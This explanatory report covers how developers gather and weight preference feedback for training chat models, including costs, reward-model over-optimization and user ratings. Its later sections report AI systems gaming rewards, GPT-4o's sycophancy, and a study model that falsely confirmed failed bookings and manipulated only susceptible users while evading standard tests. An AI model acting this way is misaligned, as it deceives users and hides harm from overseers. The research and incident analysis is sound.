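These results support using people who have guidance and tools. In the separate experiment on labelling conditions, people without either added only 0.4 points. The researchers couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models for AI-only labelling on a large scale. Their comparison dates from 2025, and current models might need less help.

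In another test, people working without AI tools matched the human-checked labels more often than AI models without human guidance did, but people and AI together matched them most often.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

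The last method has some advantage in this test because its examples come from the same human-checked set that serves as the answer key. It can score well by matching that set's conventions, even when its answers are wrong.

The researchers also give an example budget, but it is too optimistic. It divides $50,000 among 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each, and checks on several million more comparisons at $0.01 each. The human and AI labels alone would cost $50,000, and each million checks would add $10,000.

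### Labels from a small model

A labelling model can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The small models labelled the rest, and a larger language model trained on their labels. Each label's weight depended on the small model's confidence:

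weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the probability that the small model gives to its own choice. A label with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9, one with 75% confidence has a weight of 0.5, and one with confidence close to 50% has a weight close to 0.

The small models matched only 63% to 69% of the human labels, yet their weighted labels usually gave better results than human ones. Using 30% of the human labels this way beat training on all of them in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because a small model learns what many labels have in common and doesn't reproduce each person's mistakes. The weights then reduce the influence of the labels most likely to be wrong.

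Success was measured by how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of its starting model. For most of the datasets, the reward model was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and each result came from a single run. No people compared the final answers, so if the small model and the reward model favor the same kinds of answer, the method will look better than it is. Its advantage over human labels also shrank for some of the largest language models.

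Afzali and colleagues got good results even when they kept only the small model's most confident labels, whereas active selection picks comparisons the reward model is uncertain about. The two approaches are compatible because the labels come from a model in the first case and from people in the second. It is often worth paying a person to label a comparison that the model is unsure about, but the model's own labels are least reliable on those comparisons. This suggests having AI label the comparisons it can judge confidently and people label the rest.

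### The case for mostly AI labels

The argument for AI labels is strongest when their errors are random. If an AI label costs one cent, the hypothetical team pays $2.01 for an ordinary comparison instead of $6, so $600,000 buys almost 300,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Under the signal rule, AI labels are then better value than 75% accurate human labels, as long as the AI is more than about 64.5% accurate.

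Preparing a long expert conversation costs $60 whether a person or an AI labels it, so replacing a $40 human label saves less. The AI has to be right more than 69% of the time for its labels to be better value than a person's.

AI labels are also quick to produce, and a developer can relabel all the comparisons after changing the instructions. They are a natural choice for mathematics and code, where AI models often did better than Skywork's human labellers. When a question is too specialised for a team's labellers and the team can't afford experts, AI with search tools may be the only practical option.

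### Shared errors and hard judgments

The calculation fails when the AI makes the same mistake throughout the data, because shared errors don't average out. A single AI labeller brings the same biases to every comparison, whereas biases vary across a large group of people.

Asking several AI models helps only if they make different mistakes. When Skywork researchers filtered data with two of their older reward models, people agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one and 72% of those kept by the other. Combining the two models gave 71% agreement. Sixteen of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

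AI judgment can also be poor on hard questions. The Skywork researchers report results on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons where one answer is correct and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% with little reasoning and 86.2% with a lot. More reasoning raised o3-mini's score from 83.3% to 100% on code, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. These models are now old, and newer ones should do better, but a developer still has to test its labelling model on each kind of question.

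Such a test is much harder to build where no answer is provably correct. People disagree on matters of taste, which limits how well anyone can measure an AI labeller on them. An AI that matches the majority 84% of the time may still consistently get a minority's preferences wrong.

### How much of the feedback still comes from people

The public doesn't know how much of the feedback used to train today's leading models comes from humans. Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of such models don't disclose their preference data.

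The Skywork researchers, who trained an open reward model, say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons, or at most 2% of the 26 million they kept. They also say the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the comparisons kept.

Human labels can have a large influence even when they are a small share of the total. Here they trained one of the two filtering models, tested the other and supplied the examples for the AI judges. They also make up a larger share of the cost than of the labels. At the prices in the researchers' budgeting example, 100,000 human labels would cost $50,000, about a tenth of the total for curating all 40 million comparisons.

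### Dividing the work between people and AI

Before dividing its budget, the hypothetical team can measure where AI labels are reliable. It sorts its prompts into ten kinds and takes 200 comparisons from each. Labellers with three times the usual time and full access to tools judge all 2,000 comparisons. This costs $14 per comparison, including preparation, or $28,000 in total. The team then checks how often the AI and the ordinary labellers each match these careful labels. With 200 comparisons of each kind, the standard error of each agreement rate is about 3 percentage points.

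The table gives invented results for four of the kinds. The cost of matching one clean label is the price of an ordinary comparison divided by its worth under the signal rule.

| Kind of comparison | AI is right | Cost with AI | Ordinary labellers are right | Cost with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and code | 90% | $3 | 80% | $17 |
| Tone and style | 65% | $22 | 75% | $24 |
| Specialist advice | 55% | $201 | 60% | $150 |
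| User insists on a false claim | 45% | No amount is enough | 70% | $38 |

The team should have AI label comparisons about facts and code, and have people label conversations where a user insists on a false claim. For specialist advice, experts who are right 90% of the time would be cheaper than either, at about $66 per clean label, even though each of their labels costs $40. For tone and style, the costs are almost equal, and the team might choose people so that a single model's taste doesn't shape every answer.

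For the kinds of comparisons it leaves to AI, the team can send the least confident labels to people, but only after checking how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If the AI is right just 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a cutoff at 95% will let many errors through. A cutoff also misses mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence, so the team needs to check some labels at random.

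Having people carefully check 1,000 of 100,000 AI labels costs $12,000 at $12 each. If the AI is wrong in 15% of them, the team should read those 150 cases and look for a pattern before it buys more labels. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the labelling model or starts comparing responses from a new version of its language model, because an AI that judged the old responses well may misjudge the new ones.

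## Collecting again as the model's answers change

A dataset can include every kind of prompt that matters and still lack coverage, because coverage also depends on the responses. Labellers judge the answers a model writes at the time of collection. Training then changes which answers are common, until the model regularly writes responses unlike any the labellers compared. The reward model still scores these responses, but its scores for them are largely unreliable.

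### When the score rises and quality falls

In an early example, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), researchers trained agents on nine games using human feedback in place of the games' own scores. In one test, they froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprint the result in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and explain that once an agent finds a loophole in a frozen reward model, no new feedback can close it. The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games keep a true score, which chatbots lack.

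In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers measured the same effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons, and a language model then trained against them. Its true quality first rose and then fell, following the curve

true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

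Here d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The starting model has a quality of zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.3, quality peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10, falls to 2.0 at 20, and is below zero at 30.

The researchers describe two main causes. Reward models make random errors, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing those whose scores were raised by error, which slows the improvement. The reward model may also have learned a pattern, such as longer answers being better, that stops holding once answers become unusually long. The researchers think this second cause is mainly what makes quality fall. They also found that the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping training early, and didn't raise the quality reached at a given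 distance from that model.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists use a coverage coefficient to measure the gap between the data and the trained model. For each prompt and response, they divide the probability that the trained model writes that response by the probability that the data source does. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios.

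| | Data source | Trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Response B | 10% | 80% | 8 |

The coefficient in this example is 8. Suppose the reward model's score is off by 0.1 for A and by 1 for B. Its average squared error is 0.109 on the source's responses (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) and 0.802 on the trained model's, or 7.4 times as much. The coefficient means this error can't increase by more than a factor of 8.

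If the source produced B only 0.1% of the time, the coefficient would be 800. Labels on B would also be scarce, because about two of every 1,000 response pairs drawn from the source would compare A with B, instead of 180.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this coefficient to compare DPO with RLHF that has a separate reward model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means a limit on the coefficient for every model that training could produce. Without it, DPO can fit the labels almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective. Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, and the ideal model would write A 60% of the time and B 40%. DPO might settle on 59% and 39%, and give the other 2% to a response C that no labeller has seen. In this proof, DPO does badly on the objective because the starting model never writes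 C, which makes the distance between the two models infinite. The proof doesn't depend on C being a bad answer, but C could be one, since the data has no labels for it.

RLHF with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, a limit on the coefficient for models within a certain distance of the starting model. If scores always lie between −5 and 5, training can raise the average score by at most 10. With a penalty weight of 1, the penalty for moving further than 10 from the starting model would therefore exceed any possible gain in score.

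For both methods, the guaranteed limit on lost quality is proportional to the coefficient times the square root of the average squared error. A coefficient of 8 allows eight times as much loss as a coefficient of 1, and offsetting that would require an average squared error 64 times smaller. Language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the coefficient is never infinite, but it can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

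"Online" in the title means the model writes new responses during training. A fixed reward model scores them, so the method needs no new human labels. Song and colleagues also add new, unlabelled responses to DPO and use them to measure and limit how far the model moves from its starting point. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the distance from 69 to 49. A team that uses DPO could try this before paying for another batch of labels.

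In later work, Aouad and colleagues give a rule that the permitted distance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 then justifies only about 25% more distance, so collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers is a slow way to make further training safe. Their theory covers a single dataset, and they leave collection that adapts to earlier results for future work. Chen, Chi and colleagues write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that complete results on how much data reinforcement learning needs still exist only for relatively basic settings. Teams therefore have to rely on experiments to decide when to collect again.

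### Fresh comparisons against old or borrowed ones

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the labellers, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote the responses, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the language model's true score fell below zero once training had moved it far enough from its starting point. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances.

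The improvement persisted even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons. Since the first reward model had the same amount of data, this is good evidence that fresh comparisons help even without increasing the amount of training data. Training on all 4,000 comparisons worked best, so the old ones were still useful. The models were tiny by current standards, and the labellers were simulated, so they didn't get tired or change their minds.

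*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, the developers collected feedback on the previous version's conversations and retrained the reward models. In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight versions released from the public launch onwards increased engagement over the baseline. These tests compared whole models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the new feedback. Engagement can also rise without the answers getting better.

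Fresh labels matter less when the model doesn't have to change much. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times while the language model was training. In their experiments, collecting labels during training was important for summarization but not for simpler changes of style. New comparisons can correct a reward model's predictions of what labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own biases, such as the preference for copied sentences in that project.

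Borrowed reward models carry a related risk. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results dropped when the reward model and language model had different origins, even when the reward model had top benchmark scores. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't close the gap. Benchmark scores predicted performance much better when a reward model only had to choose the best of 16 answers from the starting model, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

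Part of this difference may come from how far each method moves the model's output. Choosing the best of N answers moves it by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers, while reinforcement learning can move it much further. The experiments varied the reward model's origin and training prompts but didn't isolate the source of the responses it learned from, so they are only indirect evidence for on-policy data. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished reward model. A team can do that with public comparisons and its own starting model, without buying any labels.

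On-policy data contains no good answers to the kinds of question a model always answers badly, so comparing two of the model's answers to such a question only identifies the less bad one. A batch can therefore include both pairs of the model's own answers and pairs that match one of its answers with a response from an expert or a stronger model.

### How many rounds to plan

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also gives a formula for the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the total distance stays the same, the gain in true quality is

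b × d × log k

In the example with a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 20, one round gives a quality of 2.0, two give 6.2 and four give 10.3. Quality rises by 4.2 each time the number of rounds doubles. The gain comes entirely from b, so new rounds don't help with the random errors that slow improvement from the start.

The formula overestimates the benefit of extra rounds on a fixed budget. It assumes that every round works as well as the first, but doubling the number of rounds halves the comparisons in each. Wolf and colleagues found that for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

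They also tested where the language model should start in each round. Returning to the original starting model was most reliable. When training continued from the latest version, the model couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the original and latest versions gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Returning to the original model discards some computation but no labels, because the new reward model can still learn from all of them.

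### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta collected the human comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 batches, averaging about 100,000 comparisons each, and used RLHF to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before starting each new version, the researchers gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. They took the two answers in each pair from different variants of the model to make the answers more varied.

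The researchers held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. This lets a developer check whether a new reward model works on both old answers and the latest ones. Later batches contained more pairs that labellers found hard to tell apart, so falling accuracy from one batch to the next could reflect harder comparisons, an outdated reward model, or both.

Meta kept older public datasets in the mixture because the researchers saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. They also started each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give higher scores to invented facts.

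Up to the third version, Meta trained each version of its chat model on the best answers from only the version just before it. This made the third version worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this fixed such losses, but they give no figures. Meta never ran the same project with all the feedback bought at once, so its experience doesn't show how much the weekly schedule contributed.

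### Detecting an outdated reward model

The hypothetical team can buy its comparisons in batches and use this procedure to decide when the next one is due:

1. Buy a batch, hold back 1,000 comparisons for testing, and train four reward models on the rest from different random starting points.
2. Train the language model against one of them, saving a copy at regular intervals.
3. For each copy, record its distance from the starting model and how often the four reward models disagree about which of two answers is better.
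4. When either number rises sharply, pay people to compare the newest copy's answers with those of the copy before it.
5. If people's choices no longer follow the score, return to the last copy that passed and collect the next batch from its answers. Then retrain the reward models on all the comparisons so far.

Suppose the reward model predicts that the newest copy of the model will win 65% of comparisons with the previous one, but people choose it in only 51% of 400 comparisons. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Labeling mistakes shouldn't explain it either, because the reward model learned from labels with the usual share of mistakes. At $6 per comparison, the check costs $2,400.

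The team should also run this check at fixed intervals, because every warning sign can fail.

| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Distance from the starting model rises | Misses large changes in rare responses |
| Reward models disagree more often | Misses errors that all of them share |
| Accuracy falls on the newest batch | Harder comparisons have the same effect |
| People's choices stop following the score | Misses biases that labellers share |

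Distance is an average, so it can stay small while a dangerous response becomes much more common. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the coverage coefficient is at least 1,000, but the distance may be only 0.06. The same distance can also come with very different amounts of over-optimization under different training methods, so a team should set its alarm level from its own earlier runs.

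Disagreement between reward models may be more useful as a warning than in training. Wolf and colleagues found that training against the average score of reward models from several rounds was not clearly better than using only the newest one. With a larger reward model, though, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the data. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent's uncertainty could help determine when to ask people for feedback.

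A reward model may match fewer labels in the newest batch because it is outdated or because the comparisons are harder. To tell these causes apart, the team can test the old and retrained reward models on the same held-back comparisons from that batch. If the old model matches 58% of the labels and the retrained one matches 66%, retraining gained 8 points. Even a perfect reward model might not score much above 66% if most of the pairs are close in quality.

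### One purchase or four

The team could spend its $600,000 on ordinary comparisons all at once or in four equal batches. Suppose each extra round costs $15,000 for staff time, checks and retraining.

| | One purchase | Four purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra rounds | $0 | $45,000 |
| Total comparisons | 100,000 | 92,500 |
| Comparisons of the starting model's answers | 100,000 | 23,125 |
| Comparisons of later versions' answers | 0 | 69,375 |
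| Comparisons behind the first reward model | 100,000 | 23,125 |

Splitting the purchase only slightly reduces the final reward model's accuracy. Under the 2022 formula for reward model accuracy, having 92,500 comparisons instead of 100,000 lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points. The first reward model has less than a quarter of the data and is about 2.2 points less accurate, so the team should train less far in the first round. In return, three-quarters of the team's comparisons concern answers that the starting model might rarely or never have written.

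Buying labels in four rounds also lets the team correct unclear instructions and direct later batches to the kinds of prompts where the model is weakest. If people still prefer the higher-scoring answers after the third round, the team can spend the last quarter of the money on something else, such as expert labels. The main drawback is time. If collecting, retraining and checking take four weeks per round, the project lasts 16 weeks instead of four. The team also has to reserve labellers for each round without knowing exactly when its model will be ready.

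Buying all the feedback at once makes sense when the model will stay close to its starting point, as with a small change of style, or when the reward model will only be used to choose among the starting model's answers. It also suits a team with a fixed release date a few weeks away. That team should still keep a few thousand dollars for fresh comparisons during training, so it can tell when to stop.

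Comparisons for rare, serious situations are harder to split across rounds. If the team reserves $120,000 for 1,200 expert comparisons on 40 situations, dividing them evenly over four rounds leaves only seven or eight per situation in each round. But $60 of the $100 price of each comparison pays for preparing the conversation, which the team can reuse with new replies from the latest model. It could buy 600 comparisons in the first round for $60,000, then have experts judge new replies to 500 of the same conversations in each of the next three rounds, for $20,000 a round. The team would then have half as many different conversations but 2,100 comparisons in total.

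## Using feedback from real users after release

Once a developer releases a model, its users supply much of the feedback the developer had been paying labellers for. They bring real problems and read answers from the current version, and some show whether they liked those answers. If users react to 1 in 1,000 answers on a service with a million messages a day, the developer collects about 30,000 reactions a month. At $4 a label, the hypothetical team would pay its labellers $120,000 for that many judgments.

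Free ratings from users are less useful than they may seem, partly because the users who give them are not typical. Suppose users are satisfied with 80,000 of 100,000 answers, and they give a thumbs up to one in 1,000 of the answers that satisfy them and a thumbs down to one in 100 of the rest. The developer receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so 71% of the ratings are negative even though users were satisfied with 80% of the answers. Users also rarely check facts, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may not notice a wrong one. Some people may rate in bad faith.

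Users can rate an answer, for example with a thumbs up, or choose between two answers. Developers can also infer what users thought of an answer from what they do next, such as rephrasing the request.

### Explicit ratings

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to its messages. About 0.1% of messages received one. The reactions were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

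The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had a Love reaction. They counted every answer without a reaction as a negative example, so a correct tax answer that someone used but didn't react to counted the same as a useless one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) avoids this assumption by treating what a user prefers and whether the user reacts as separate variables. A team could apply this distinction by asking a random sample of users whether an answer helped. If the survey shows that pleased users react five times as often in companionship chats as elsewhere, each reaction in those chats should count a fifth as much.

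Meta's reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model using a mixture of scores for helpfulness, safety and Love. They compared three versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

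| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction in the training data. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing, which is an example of over-optimization.

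Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but only differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means labellers would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's 9.7% gain in reactions is also uncertain. A million prompts per version produced only about 1,000 reactions each, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

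### Choices between two shown answers

A single rating may reflect the topic, the user's mood or something the model wrote earlier. Showing two answers to the same prompt removes much of this confusion, because both follow the same conversation.

Han and colleagues tested how much it matters that responses are compared in pairs. They took human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one response from each and marked it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full comparisons. The gap narrowed as the data grew and was marginal above 100,000 examples. However, Anthropic paid workers to judge the pairs, so the test leaves out the main weakness of ratings from real users, which is that users decide when to give them.

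Asking users to choose also interrupts them, and people who visit a site to compare chatbots may not want the same things as people using one for work. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared conversations from the comparison site Chatbot Arena (now Arena) with those in WildChat. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and badly defined tasks. This fits the earlier result that a reward model trained on Arena votes predicted other Arena visitors' choices well but did worse on most other tests.

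### Signals in later messages

Most users never press a feedback button, but many write another message. Someone who rephrases a request or points out a mistake has given feedback without being asked.

Studies of WildChat disagree about how often users give feedback during conversations. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found feedback in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages as 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Arena by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defines feedback. Liu and colleagues counted requests such as adding a label to a chart's axis, which could be a complaint about the first chart or simply the next step.

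Detecting feedback automatically adds errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models should do better, but a correctly detected complaint may still be useless for general training. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad.

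To see whether complaints can improve a model, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn a complaint. It wrote one set after seeing the complaint and one set without seeing it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. These are the scores for WildChat data:

| | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Long questions, Vicuna | Long questions, Mistral |
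|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, which use a different scale. The long questions gave clearer instructions, and the researchers suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes made the models follow such instructions less closely.

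Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the AI judges that score such experiments are at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model that revised the answers fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while a small model fixed 78% and 43%. When the large model had fixed an error only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time.

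They repeated the experiment on 1,000 real complaints, after an AI model had excluded the roughly half that wouldn't apply to other users asking the same question. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. This evidence is weaker because success meant doing what the complaint asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint, and because the AI judge's verdicts agreed only slightly with a person's. But the planted errors show that AI judges can miss a real correction, so the complaints in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have helped more than the scores suggest.

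Shi and colleagues got better results by turning user complaints into 20,281 comparisons. The response that drew the complaint became the rejected one, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred one from a summary of what the user wanted. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 3 model trained on these comparisons beat one trained on UltraFeedback prompts in 45.5% of contests and lost in 38.8%. With Qwen 2, the same method gave almost no advantage on standard tests. Since GPT-4 wrote all the preferred responses, the users' contribution was to show where and how the old ones failed.

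Peng and colleagues trained reward models directly on 186,000 answers, each with a grade inferred from the user's next message. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on a test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the original RewardBench, their model was well behind, at 86.0% against 95.1%. Complaints about errors therefore seem to contain information that Love reactions lack. With the same amount of data, reward models were consistently better when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

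Refusals were the weak point because users often complain when a model correctly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model can learn from these complaints that refusing is bad. The researchers used an AI model to find and correct 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a correct refusal then rose from 28.5% to 90.4%, but its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. A few hundred labels can thus determine how cautious a model becomes, so developers have to choose the level of caution deliberately.

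### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of an update that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on April 29, 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed three days later with more detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

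Before release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

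The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

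The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. Its measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are helpful.

Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused. In the first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and try some updates on volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

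### Training that targets susceptible users

The GPT-4o problem became obvious within days. A model that flattered or misled only the few people who reward it would be much harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such a model using simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users about personal problems, made bookings, advised on risky decisions and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

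Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed, because users couldn't see the error message and gave better ratings to good news. In conversations about personal problems, where every simulated user rewarded encouragement, it learned to support drug use, theft and violence.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal conversations respond this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

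Paid labellers are harder for a model to target than users, whose messages and stored history reveal a lot about them before they rate an answer. The model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share.

Two obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced harmful behaviour in the personal conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. When 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

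Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made these users easy to exploit, and they tested no real people. Their experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often that would happen in a product.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the mechanism. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude agreed emphatically with claims it should have questioned, such as a user's belief that they were under surveillance. They also examined conversations users had rated over the previous year. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, moral judgments or actions received a thumbs up more often than average.

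People who choose to rate may differ from those who don't. A higher approval rate also doesn't prove that training on the ratings would make a model worse. But Meta's experiment shows that training on real reactions can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Neither study tested whether a released model learns to single out susceptible users.

Paid labels don't remove the problem entirely. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the response with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or decisions.

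### A procedure for using the feedback

User feedback is safest when it is used to find failures and trained labellers decide what a good answer would have been. Suppose the hypothetical team's labellers find a serious fault in 60% of answers with a thumbs down and in 10% of answers chosen at random. At $4 a label, finding each fault costs an average of $6.67 among the thumbs-down answers and $40 in the random sample. The team still needs to label some randomly chosen answers, because users can't report errors they don't notice, such as a false booking confirmation.

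For each failure, the team can have its current model write two new answers to the same prompt and ask a labeller to compare them. The labeller should first choose without seeing the user's rating or complaint, then read the complaint and choose again. The first choice is independent of the user's opinion, and the second can catch an error that only the user spotted. The labeller should also record whether the complaint would apply to other people with the same question.

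A team that wants to train on the ratings themselves should first measure how reliable they are. It can take 200 answers with a thumbs up and 200 with a thumbs down from each kind of conversation and have labellers with full access to tools check them. It can then weight the ratings from each kind by their remaining signal, 1 − 2e, where e is the share of ratings that contradict the labellers' verdicts. The match rates in this table are invented.

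| Kind of conversation | Ratings match labellers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code the user can run | 80% | 0.6 |
| Writing and style | 70% | 0.4 |
| Medical and legal facts | 55% | 0.1 |
| User wants approval for a risky plan | 35% | Leave out |

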